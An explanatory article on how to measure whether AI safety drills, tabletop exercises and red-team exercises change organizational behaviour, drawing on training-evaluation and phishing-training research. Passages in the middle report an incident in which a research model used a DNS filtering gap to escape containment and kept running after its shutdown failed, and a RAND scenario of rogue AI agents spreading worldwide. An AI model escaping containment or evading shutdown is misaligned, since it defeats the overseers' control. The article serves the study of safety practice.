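# Measuring whether AI safety drills and red-team exercises change what organizations do

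## What safety exercises are for and what counts as an effect

A safety exercise is a planned activity in which people rehearse, test or learn a response to a safety problem. Hospitals, airlines and emergency services have long run such exercises, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now run them too. Evaluating an exercise means finding out whether people and teams later acted differently because of it.

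*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that in October 2026 executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for the aftermath of a catastrophe involving AI. The event they had in mind was most likely a cyberattack that would cut people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that teams there "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", but said the company did not treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Such an exercise, in which participants say what they would do as a scenario unfolds, is called a tabletop exercise.

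The evidence needed to show that these sessions helped depends on their purpose. According to Curi, the planning centres on educating members of Congress, because the executives want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a first disaster. A company might therefore call the sessions a success if it had a draft bill ready when the disaster happened. Someone worried about the disaster itself would want to know whether rehearsing led the company to cut off the model or warn the victims sooner. Even a real disaster might not settle that, because it would happen only once, and a company that coped well might have coped just as well without rehearsing.

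### The kinds of exercise

A tabletop exercise needs little more than a room, a scenario and someone to lead the discussion. In June 2024 the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a US government body that works with companies on cybersecurity, brought more than 50 AI experts to Microsoft's offices in Virginia for a four-hour exercise. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), officials from OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir took part, and the scenario dealt with how government and industry could share information about current threats.

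In a drill, people carry out the response instead of discussing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) includes a rule that a company could practice this way. When OpenAI's monitoring software detects that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. To drill this rule, a company would send its engineers a realistic alarm and have them actually pause a training run.

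A red-team exercise is an authorized attempt to make a system or organization fail in order to find its weaknesses. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, during which it red-teamed the computing environments where it trains and tests its models. It is also building automated exercises in which its models test the barriers around those environments with simulated attacks.

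Staff training teaches knowledge or skills, often without rehearsing an emergency. For example, a developer might teach the engineers who receive alarms to read a record of a model's actions and distinguish a harmless oddity from an attempt to bypass a safeguard.

A safety culture programme tries to change something more diffuse, the habits and expectations that govern whether anyone speaks up or stops work when a deadline is close. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 have elements of one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any of the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) continues. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a second person must write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety argument, and each senior leader who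 reviews the argument can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for its safety argument and for any incident response, and OpenAI has made safety responsibility part of performance reviews. The veto is a formal power, and whether a leader would use it against a late and expensive run depends on the company's culture.

### Training people, testing a system, exploring a question

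Organizers run exercises for different purposes, and a measure of success that suits one purpose can mislead badly for another.

If an exercise is meant to train people, the evidence of its effect is what they do afterwards. Engineers may fumble a drill and then handle a real alarm well a month later, in which case the drill served its purpose.

When an exercise is meant to test a system, the failures are the useful part. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI on September 20, 2026 that exposed the kind of fault a test should find. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown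 then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If a drill had triggered the automatic shutdown a week earlier, OpenAI might have learned of the fault in time to fix it, even if the staff taking part had learned nothing. Finding a fault makes the organization safer only if someone repairs it. A test with no failures is harder to interpret, since the system may be sound or the test may have been easy.

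Exercises can also explore questions that nobody can yet answer. RAND, a US policy research organization, built its "Day After AGI" exercises for this. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a contested term; one common definition is AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human.) *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a single scenario over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. In the opening turn, a cyberattack on robots, vehicles, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in the game, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls, which are now spreading through digital systems worldwide.

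Each session took two hours and required no preparation, so that RAND could repeat it with varied groups. The researchers wanted to know what issues participants were trying to understand, what capabilities they wished they had, and what plans someone should write in advance. They found that almost everything depended on identifying the attacker. If China was responsible, participants wanted to move quickly to pre-empt it in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they could hardly do both. All four groups also doubted whether the government could carry out a wide shutdown of the systems at risk.

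Useful questions about RAND's robot insurgency exercise are whether separate groups raised the same issues, whether those issues were new to the organizers, and whether anyone later wrote the missing plans. Asking whether the participants got better at managing such an insurgency would make little sense, because RAND did not set out to train them and 33 of the 50 were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. The groups' concerns overlapped fairly well. The attacker's identity came up in every run, although only two groups discussed the public's reaction. The evidence that the issues were new is weaker, because the research team deliberately built the scenario around loss of control, and a wish for better tools to analyse rogue AI follows almost directly from that. Smith and colleagues also had notetakers record capabilities that the discussion only implied, so part of the resulting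 list is the analysts' own inference.

Many organizers hope to serve several purposes with one exercise, but those purposes can conflict. Announcing the date of a drill gives engineers time to study the procedure, which is good for training but ruins the drill as a test of how fast they would respond at three in the morning. RAND's team made small changes to its scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, which was sensible for exploration but would have spoiled a comparison of how well different groups did.

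### Four levels of evidence from one drill

In the late 1950s Donald Kirkpatrick, an American workplace training researcher, proposed sorting the evidence about a training course into four levels: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. Evaluators still use the scheme, although critics dispute the assumption that success at one level leads to success at the next.

A developer might drill a 30-minute rule like OpenAI's by sending its on-call engineers a mock alarm and having them pause a real but unimportant training job. Reaction is what the engineers thought of the drill. The organizers measure it with a questionnaire that asks whether the drill was enjoyable or tedious and how confident the engineers now feel. These ratings are easy to collect.

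Learning is the knowledge or skill the engineers gain during the exercise. The organizers might ask them, before and after, who has the authority to pause a run and what should happen if the half-hour ends with the cause still unclear. They might also watch each engineer operate the stop control without help.

Behaviour is what the engineers do later, at work, when no one has told them to expect anything. Carrying a lesson over from the course to the job is usually called transfer. To measure it, the organizers could wait for the next genuine alarm. Since these may be rare, they could instead use an unannounced probe, a realistic test event whose timing the people tested do not know. They would then observe whether, at minute 30 with the cause still unclear, the engineer pauses the run or asks for ten more minutes.

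Results are what the organization and everyone else gain in the end: fewer hours in which a misbehaving model keeps running, less stolen data, fewer outsiders harmed. In the September incident at OpenAI, behaviour and results came apart. Someone acknowledged the alert within three minutes, which is prompt by any standard, and the model still ran for two and a half hours more because a machine did not do its part. (If that alert fell under the August rule, people overran the limit as well, by about two hours.)

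Drill results can improve even when behaviour doesn't change. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stopping system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, whether a person or an automated rule makes that decision. An evaluator judging a drill for engineers should therefore time the period from alarm to decision separately from the period from decision to halt. Practice can shorten the time engineers take to decide, but the time from decision to halt depends mostly on the software.

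### What counts as an effect

The effect of an exercise is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it. Evaluation is difficult mostly because nobody can directly observe what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose a developer in OpenAI's position drilled its engineers in October 2026 and found that they stopped misbehaving runs far faster in November than in September. The drill might have caused the improvement, but so might a new stopping system or a frightening incident that every engineer had heard about. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes.

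The same gap can make a useful exercise look useless. OpenAI had red-teamed its research environments by August, and in September a model got out of one. The escape does not show that the red-teaming failed, because without it there might have been three escapes. There might also have been just the same one, so the incident record alone is not enough to tell whether the red-teaming helped.

The standard remedy is to add a control group of comparable people or teams who do not get the exercise during the comparison period. They use the same new software and hear the same alarming news as everyone else, so these influences largely cancel out when the evaluator compares the groups. If engineers volunteer for the drill, however, the groups will not be comparable, because the keen ones will sign up and they would probably have done better anyway. Randomization avoids this problem by assigning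 the exercise by chance. On average, this balances the groups on keenness, experience and night shifts, as well as on traits that nobody recorded.

A made-up example shows how researchers report the outcome. A company has 200 on-call engineers and picks 100 at random for a shutdown drill. Three months later it sends all 200 an unannounced probe, and 60 of the drilled engineers pause the run in time, compared with 45 of the control group.

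The plainest way to state the effect is to subtract 45 per cent from 60 per cent, which gives 15 percentage points. It can also be stated as a 33 per cent increase in timely pauses, since 15 is a third of 45. Both statements are correct, but they leave very different impressions, especially when the starting figure is small. A rise from 3 engineers in 100 to 4 in 100 is also a 33 per cent increase, but only one percentage point.

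Many studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the number of people to whom it happened divided by the number to whom it did not. For the drilled engineers, the odds of a timely pause are 60 to 40, or 1.5. For the control group, they are 45 to 55, or about 0.82. Dividing 1.5 by 0.82 gives an odds ratio of about 1.8, where 1 would mean no difference. The drilled engineers were 33 per cent more likely to pause in time, but readers often take an odds ratio of 1.8 to mean 80 per cent more likely. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two probabilities only when the event is rare in both groups.

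Chance might still have put a few extra careful engineers in the drilled group. A confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. It is a range calculated from the data by a method whose ranges would include the true effect in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95 per cent. In the example, the interval runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points, so the drill probably helped, but the benefit could be trivial or very large.

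With only 20 engineers in each group and the same proportions (12 timely pauses against 9), the interval would run from about 16 percentage points worse to about 46 points better. A trial this small cannot distinguish a useless drill from a very good one or a mildly harmful one, so an interval that includes zero does not prove that the drill had no effect. A company with 40 engineers on call could run a fair trial and still get this result.

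## Why participants' ratings say little about later behaviour

Most evaluations of workplace training go no further than a questionnaire for participants. Any organization can hand one out after a drill, while few have 200 engineers to randomize. In the mid-1990s, the American Society for Training and Development surveyed companies and found that they collected participants' ratings for more than 90 per cent of their courses, tested what people had learned in about a third, and looked at behaviour on the job in about a tenth.

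Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues (1998), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria*, cited those figures and investigated whether ratings could stand in for the evidence that companies were not collecting. Their meta-analysis pooled the results of 34 earlier studies, which included 111 correlations. A correlation measures how closely two things rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). The researchers separated ratings of enjoyment from ratings of usefulness, such as whether the training was relevant to the job. They counted only job performance measured some time after the training as transfer.

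### How weak the relationship is

Participants' ratings of how much they enjoyed a course had an average correlation of 0.07 with transfer, the measure of their later behaviour. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variance in later behaviour that the ratings account for, which is about 0.5 per cent.

Suppose an evaluator bets that an engineer who enjoyed a drill more than the median participant will also behave better than the median in the next real alarm. If ratings and behaviour both follow a bell curve (strictly, a bivariate normal distribution), the chance of winning is 50 per cent plus arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between them. For r = 0.07, the second term is about 0.022, so the evaluator wins about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

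The table applies the same two calculations to each measure that Alliger and colleagues compared with transfer.

| Measure | Average correlation with transfer | Number of correlations pooled | Variance accounted for | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment ratings | 0.07 | 6 | 0.5% | 52% |
| Usefulness ratings | 0.18 | 3 | 3% | 56% |
| Ratings that mix the two | 0.21 | 9 | 4% | 57% |
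| Knowledge test straight after training | 0.11 | 16 | 1% | 54% |
| Knowledge test some time later | 0.08 | 4 | 0.6% | 53% |
| Demonstration of the skill during training | 0.18 | 7 | 3% | 56% |

Random error in the measures, such as from careless answers, barely lowers the correlation between enjoyment and transfer. The measures were fairly consistent, with an average reliability of 0.82 for enjoyment and 0.86 for transfer, where 1 would mean no random error. The standard correction for this error raises the correlation only from 0.07 to about 0.08.

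Ratings may predict later behaviour poorly partly because participants' answers vary so little. If nearly everyone ticks the top two boxes, the ratings can hardly distinguish between participants. In *Assessment of a training project of English as a media of instruction(EMI)*, which evaluated a course for university teachers, all 84 participants agreed or strongly agreed that the training had met their expectations. An organizer could not use that result to predict which participants would change their behaviour.

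Usefulness ratings predicted later behaviour better than enjoyment ratings and even knowledge tests did, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that people who are asked whether they will use a skill consider the job they are returning to as well as what they have learned, while a knowledge test measures only the learning. The usefulness result is based on only three correlations, but later work is consistent with it. *Transfer of Training* (Blume, Ford and colleagues, 2010) pooled 89 studies of what predicts transfer. It found a modest link with usefulness ratings and none with enjoyment, according to QIC-WD's *Trainee Reactions*, a 2022 research summary for US child welfare agencies.

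Replacing the questionnaire with a quiz would therefore not help much. A quiz should at least cover the behaviour that the organizer cares about. Alliger and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.16 between pairs of measures that both stuck closely to the course content, and 0.04 where one of the two strayed from it. (Most of the measures that strayed were ratings, so this is partly the same finding again.)

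### Comparing people and comparing exercises

These correlations mostly compare people who took the same course, so they show whether the participants who liked it best were the ones who later used it. An organizer choosing between two exercises needs to know whether the better-liked one changes more behaviour, and the answer to that can be different.

Suppose participants rate a company's friendly discussion of its shutdown procedure 4.6 out of 5 and its exhausting night drill 3.4. Within each group, the engineers who gave higher ratings might do slightly better in a later test, but everyone who did the night drill might do better than everyone who took part in the discussion. Ratings would then correlate positively with test results within each exercise, yet the company would be wrong to choose the exercise with the higher rating.

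Universities come closest to testing this directly, because they often split a large course into sections with different teachers and a common exam. Researchers can then compare each section's average rating of its teacher with its average exam score. A 1981 meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.43, and universities have long cited it to justify judging teachers by student ratings.

*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) re-examined the original studies and found that the high correlation between ratings and learning came largely from very small ones. One study of five class sections had a correlation of 0.92, and one of eight sections had −0.94. The largest, with 190 sections, had 0.04. Pooling all the studies gave 0.16 or 0.23, depending on the method. Small studies are more likely to be published if they find something striking, and once Uttl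 and colleagues allowed for this, they concluded that ratings and learning had no significant relationship.

They also left out two studies of military training, with 89 and 106 classes, because these did not take place in colleges. Their correlations were 0.19 and 0.40. A company that trains its own staff may resemble the military more than a university, so we can't rule out that better-liked instructors sometimes teach more. All of these studies measured learning, not whether better-liked courses change what people do at work.

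### Learning more while feeling that one has learned less

Participants sometimes give the more effective method the lower rating. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a randomized experiment in two introductory physics courses at Harvard.

In the twelfth week of term, the researchers randomly split each course into two groups for two consecutive classes, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. One group had an active class on equilibrium and a lecture on fluids, and the other had the reverse, so each of the 149 students experienced both methods. In the active classes, students tried to solve sample problems in small groups while the instructor went round asking questions and helping. The instructor then explained the full solution. In the lectures, the instructor solved the same problems while students listened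 and filled in the answers. Both methods used the same slides, handouts and solutions. The person who wrote the tests worked from a list of learning objectives without seeing the class materials, and the instructors did not see the tests.

At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a 12-question test. After active classes, their test scores were 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) higher, but their ratings of their own learning were 0.56 standard deviations lower. On a bell curve, these differences would move an average student to about the 68th percentile for test score and about the 29th for the feeling of having learned.

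The researchers then interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen had found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures, and 14 mentioned frustration and confusion. Nobody complained about working in groups. Deslauriers and colleagues think that a smooth lecture makes the material feel easy, and that beginners, who are poor judges of their own progress, mistake this ease for learning. Struggling with a problem teaches them, but it also makes them aware of what they do not understand.

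A demanding safety drill could easily have the same effect. An engineer who spends ten minutes failing to find the stop control may feel incompetent and rate the drill poorly, but will probably remember where the control is. A pleasant talk about the stop control would reassure everyone and probably get higher ratings.

Active teaching does not always get lower ratings, however. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran a similar crossover trial with 146 second-year medical students at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas. Students again learned more in the active sessions, by 0.27 standard deviations, but this time they also felt that they had learned more, by 0.56. They had taken team-based classes the year before, and they had only a minute or two to discuss each question, so the sessions may have felt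 less of a struggle. In both trials the active method taught more, yet the ratings moved in opposite directions. An organizer who had only the ratings would have picked the better method at Baylor and the worse one at Harvard. (Both trials tested students at the end of the class, so neither measured what anyone remembered or did months later.)

Organizers may also be able to raise ratings without changing the exercise. Near the start of a later physics course, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk on the evidence that active learning works and on how a smooth lecture can make students feel they have learned more than they did. By the end of term, more than 65 per cent of students said their view of active learning's effectiveness had significantly improved, though there was no control group and some might have changed their view without the talk. Warning engineers that a drill will feel uncomfortable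 is still sensible, because people who understand the discomfort may be more willing to come back. But the warning makes their ratings hard to compare with those of engineers who weren't warned.

### What ratings do reflect

Ratings mostly reflect the event and the person running it. In *A review and meta-analysis of the nomological network of trainee reactions*, Sitzmann, Brown and colleagues (2008) found that the instructor's style was the best predictor of ratings, with a correlation of 0.66, followed by the amount of human interaction, at 0.56. According to QIC-WD, a style that earns high ratings includes making eye contact, using people's names, moving around the room and telling jokes. Participants who are agreeable or not very anxious also give higher ratings. A company could therefore raise its scores by bringing in a more entertaining facilitator, without changing how its engineers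 respond to alarms. Similarly, when employees approve of simulated phishing (harmless imitation scam emails) or airline crews praise a teamwork course, their approval is evidence of how they felt about the training.

Ratings do carry some information, though. Sitzmann and colleagues found that people who gave higher ratings had also gained more motivation during the training (a standardized coefficient of 0.51) and more confidence in their ability to do the task (0.24). Both can help people use a skill later. But in a safety exercise, confidence is useful only if it is justified, because an engineer who is sure of the wrong shutdown procedure may be more dangerous than one who stops to check.

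The two meta-analyses disagree on whether usefulness ratings track learning better than enjoyment ratings do. Alliger and colleagues found that usefulness ratings correlated at 0.26 with a knowledge test straight after training, and enjoyment ratings at 0.02. Sitzmann and colleagues, using newer studies, found no difference between the two. The case for asking about usefulness therefore rests on the modest link between usefulness ratings and later behaviour.

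### What happens back at work

Even an accurate measure of what people learned would leave out much of what determines whether they use it. Researchers who study how training transfers to work usually sort these influences into three groups. QIC-WD's *Training Transfer* lists them as the trainee, the design of the training and the work environment. Participants fill in the form before they return to work, so their ratings can't record how the work environment then affects their use of the training.

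Suppose an engineer has learned OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing a run. The engineer found the drill clear, enjoyed it and passed the quiz. Two weeks later, an alarm goes off at night. The run has cost millions of dollars, and the last colleague who paused one had to justify it to an angry manager. The engineer asks for ten more minutes. Answers on the drill's rating form would not have predicted this unless the form included questions about managers.

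In 1996 Elwood Holton, an American researcher on workplace training, raised this problem in a sharp critique of Kirkpatrick's four levels. He argued that reaction, learning, behaviour and results are a list of outcomes rather than a model of evaluation, because the list leaves out the causes of those outcomes, such as motivation and conditions at work. In a later article, he described how this omission could mislead an evaluator. If people learn what a course teaches but do not change how they work because the workplace discourages it, an evaluator using only the four levels would conclude that the course had failed and redesign it, even though it was the organization that needed to change.

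Alliger and Janak had raised related doubts in a 1989 article. They pointed out that people who use the four levels tend to assume that each level is more informative than the one before, that each causes the next, and that all four rise and fall together. The weak correlations in the table above are strong evidence against the last assumption.

In *Invited reaction*, Kirkpatrick (1996) replied that he had never called his scheme a model, and did not mind whether people called it a model or a taxonomy as long as it helped them. That is a fair defence if evaluators use the levels as a checklist of things to measure, but Holton's objection applies when they treat the levels as a chain and take a good score on the first as a sign that good scores on the others will follow.

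Asking participants a few months later whether they now behave differently may also be unreliable, as research on diversity training suggests. *The impact of diversity training on workplace behavior* (2025) pooled 12 studies that measured behaviour at work at least three weeks after the training. In the nine studies that used self-reports, behaviour improved by an average of 0.40 standard deviations. In the two that used only other evidence, such as coworkers' ratings, the average was −0.04, or almost no change. Two studies are too few to be conclusive, and the courses differed in other ways, but people who have spent a day on a course have a reason to report that it changed them.

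The same meta-analysis also shows how self-reports can make other findings hard to interpret. Courses in which participants planned what they would do afterwards seemed to work much better than courses without planning (0.44 against 0.10). But the only two studies that used no self-reports were both of courses without planning. The planning may have helped, or the courses without it may have scored lower because they faced stricter tests.

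### Better questions for a feedback form

A feedback form is still worth handing out because participants notice faults in delivery that organizers miss, such as a confusing instruction or a video link that kept dropping. QIC-WD advises organizers to decide how they will use the answers before they write the questions. For a shutdown drill, most of the usual questions could be replaced with more useful ones.

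| Usual question | More useful question | What the organizer can do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did you enjoy the drill? | At what point were you unsure what to do next? | Rewrite the unclear instruction |
| Was the drill well organized? | Did anything fail to work, such as a pager, a login or the stop control? | Have someone repair it |
| Do you feel confident about the procedure? | If the cause is still unclear after 30 minutes, what should you do, and whose permission do you need? | Mark the answer right or wrong |
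| Was the drill useful? | When you are next on call, what could stop you from pausing a run? | Take the obstacle to the managers who can remove it |
| Did you learn a lot? | What will you do differently on your next shift? | Check later whether it happened |

The question about obstacles may be the most valuable because it draws on what participants know about their own workplace. Their familiarity with the workplace is also the most likely reason that usefulness ratings predict later behaviour better than knowledge tests do. People will probably answer the question more frankly if their manager does not read the forms. If six out of ten engineers write that they would be afraid to stop an expensive run, the company has learned something important, whatever score they gave the drill.

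Alliger and colleagues suggest asking participants about usefulness again after one, three or six months, when they have had a chance to find out, and putting similar questions to their supervisors. Since people tend to overstate how much they have changed, the follow-up should ask about events rather than impressions. An engineer asked "Has the drill improved your response to alarms?" may say yes to be polite. It is better to ask for the date of the last alarm the engineer handled and how many minutes passed before someone paused the run or ruled the alarm false, because the evaluator can check those answers against the monitoring system's log.

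## What randomized studies of security training found

Organizations already keep logs like these for simulated phishing, a very common safety exercise, recording who clicks the link in each imitation scam email. Staff usually know that these tests happen but not when, so each email tests what they do during normal work. The emails cost almost nothing to send, so researchers have been able to randomize thousands of employees at a time.

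Randomized trials of embedded training in ordinary workplaces have found small benefits, no clear benefit, or some harm. In this training, an employee who clicks a link in a simulated phishing email is taken to a web page that explains the mistake and how to avoid the next one. Many organizations use it on the theory that people learn best immediately after an error.

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

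The most informative trial took place at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly simulated phishing campaigns that the centre sent to 19,789 employees between January and October 2023. The centre had randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950 for the whole trial.

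In four of the groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page, which was either static advice or an interactive exercise with questions about an example email. Each format had a generic version and a version built around the email the employee had just fallen for. The control group saw an ordinary "page not found" error.

The emails used ten different lures, or pretexts for clicking. Each lure went to some people from all five groups in the same month, so a hard lure could not make one group look worse than another. The table shows what share of people clicked on each of six lures.

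| Lure | Control group | Range across the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Change in vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all ten lures, an average of nearly 14 per cent of the control group clicked, compared with about 12 per cent of the training groups, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since Ho and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.905 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.863 to 0.950. But no training format was consistently the best, and on a few lures the control group did better than some of the trained groups.

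The choice of lure affected click rates far more than the training did. Among all employees, click rates ranged from 1.8 per cent for the password reset email to 30.8 per cent for the vacation policy email. If a company sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June, its click rate could fall by 29 percentage points without any training.

Avoiding one phishing email was weak evidence that an employee would avoid the next. About 10 per cent of employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56 per cent had clicked at least once. Hundreds clicked on the last email after avoiding the previous seven.

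Most people who clicked barely looked at the training. Over half of training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people finished only about 24 per cent of all sessions by pressing a button at the end. (Some sessions recorded as lasting no time may come from browsers that blocked the timing software.) The completion rate was 23 per cent for first sessions and 24 per cent for later ones, so Ho and colleagues found no sign that people had grown tired of the training. Employees seem to have closed the page because they had other work to do.

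UC San Diego Health also requires every employee to take a general security course once a year. Ho and colleagues found that people who had just completed it were no less likely to click than people who had done so many months earlier. This is only an association, because the centre randomized the pages people saw after clicking, not the annual course. Employees take the course at different times partly because they joined at different times, which makes the comparison fairer. But about 16 per cent were overdue, and people who put off a security course may differ from those who don't. The study also had no group exempt from the course, so comparing recent with less recent completions would miss a small but permanent effect.

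### What a gap of 1.7 points is worth

Embedded training lowered the click rate by 1.7 percentage points per campaign, so UC San Diego Health had to assign about 59 people to it (1 / 0.017) to avoid one click. Most of those 59 would not see a training page during that campaign, because only people who click see one. The training therefore takes little staff time per avoided click, but it also provides little protection.

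Suppose a criminal sends the same email to 100 employees, and training lowers each person's chance of clicking from 12 to 10 per cent. If a single click is enough to let the attacker in, training hardly changes the organization's exposure. Assuming that people decide independently, the chance that nobody clicks is 0.88¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in a million, without training and 0.90¹⁰⁰, or about 27 in a million, with it. Training makes more difference when the attacker picks a few targets. With five recipients, the chance of at least one click falls from 47 to 41 per cent.

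The average gap probably understates how much the training helped the people who saw it. People in a training group receive embedded training only after they click, and before a typical campaign perhaps two-thirds of the group had never clicked. If the training helped only the remaining third, it made them about 5 percentage points less likely to click. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that organizations could get more from training by persuading people to finish it or by giving it to everyone in advance.

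### People who finish training may have been more careful anyway

One result at UC San Diego Health seems to favour the first idea. Among employees who received interactive training, those who had finished at least one session had 19 per cent lower odds of later clicking than those who had finished none. A company selling the training could easily present this difference as the benefit of taking it seriously.

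But employees chose whether to finish the training, so they sorted themselves into the groups that the researchers compared, a problem called self-selection. Someone who answers every question about a suspicious email during a busy shift is probably already careful with email, and might have clicked less often even without the training.

Ho and colleagues countered that if finishers were simply more careful people, those who finished static training should also have clicked less, and they did not. The argument has some force, but the two sets of finishers may not be alike. Employees could finish a static page by scrolling down and pressing a button, but had to answer every question to finish an interactive one, which they were less likely to do. Those who finished the interactive training may therefore have been more careful than those who finished the static training.

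The randomized part of the trial cannot show whether the 19 per cent benefit for people who finished interactive training is real. The two interactive groups clicked on an average of 12.0 per cent of the lures and the two static groups on 12.1 per cent, so offering interactive instead of static training made almost no difference. But so few people finished that even a real 19 per cent benefit for them would barely change these averages. Ho and colleagues left open whether the same benefit would appear if more people could be persuaded to finish.

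Self-selection can also make training look harmful. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 campaigns that a large university sent to 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one email had a 20 per cent chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9 per cent for those who did not click. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so this comparison could make the page appear to double the risk. After adjusting statistically for lasting differences between people, the researchers attributed only 1.4 to 7.1 points of the 11-point gap to clicking and being trained. They could not separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click, because every clicker saw a page and the university did not randomize anyone.

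### Training everyone in advance

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested the second idea at a US financial technology firm. The firm randomly assigned staff to a video course with a quiz, the same course followed by interactive exercises, or no training until the study was over. Within three months of the training, each person received one simulated phishing email. The analysis covered 12,511 people who completed the study.

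In the control group, 9.8 per cent clicked, compared with 10.6 per cent of those who took the course and 10.4 per cent of those who also did the exercises. Trained people were slightly more likely to report the email to the security team (9.7 per cent against 8.9), but this difference could easily be due to chance. In this study, the trained groups had completed their training before the test, so closing a web page too quickly cannot explain the result.

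The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. For legal reasons, the firm needed most employees to take the course, so the control group had only 462 people. A simple calculation from the published figures gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of training, from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower to one about 3.5 points higher. That range includes the 1.7-point benefit found at UC San Diego Health, so Rozema and Davis can rule out a large average benefit but not a small one.

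They also found signs that training helped 9 to 10 percentage points more with hard lures than with easy ones. They reported this interaction as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the difference is real, it matters a great deal, because hard lures are the ones that fool people. But the comparison depends on the fraction of the 462 controls who received a hard lure, so another trial would need to confirm it.

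An early result from the same project shows how unreliable such findings can be. In a poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), Rozema and Davis announced that interactive training had increased reporting by 37 per cent compared with the control group. They had about 4,000 participants at that stage. In the full sample, the increase was about 11 per cent (from 8.9 to 9.9 per cent of people) and no longer statistically significant.

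### A trial in which trained staff clicked more

In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed 14,733 employees of a large company with businesses in logistics, finance and transport. Over 15 months, the company sent each employee eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees, chosen at random, saw a training page whenever they took a dangerous action, such as entering a password on the fake website. The other half saw no training page.

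Each half received about 59,000 emails. The half with training clicked 3,593 times (6.1 per cent) and the half without it 3,087 times (5.2 per cent). The half with training also took more dangerous actions (2,730 against 2,155) and had more people who clicked on two or more emails (801 against 647). Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers suspected that the training page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire at the end, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that a security system had caught a real attack. The idea that the page created false security is plausible but weakly supported, because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, and even fewer remembered the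 page.

In the same trial, warnings displayed above the emails worked much better. The company randomly assigned a third of the employees to see a short, one-line warning above each simulated phishing email, a third to see a detailed warning, and a third to see none. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, the group with short warnings 1,427 times, and the group with detailed warnings 1,289 times. The short warning thus cut clicks by almost two-thirds. The benefit would probably be smaller in normal use, because the company put these warnings only on its own test emails. A real filter would also put them on some genuine messages, and staff might learn to ignore them.

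### Lessons and reminders

A training page teaches people about phishing, but it also reminds them that phishing exists and that someone has noticed their mistake. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which of these matters. They worked with a Swiss company that randomly assigned 4,554 employees to nine groups and sent everyone three simulated phishing emails over six weeks.

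In one group, people who entered a password saw the usual training page. In another, they received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group heard nothing. Among people who fell for at least one email, about 10 of 127 in the control group fell for all three, compared with 1 of 151 who had the training page and 2 of 136 who had the warning email. These differences are statistically significant, but they depend on the very few people who fell for all three emails.

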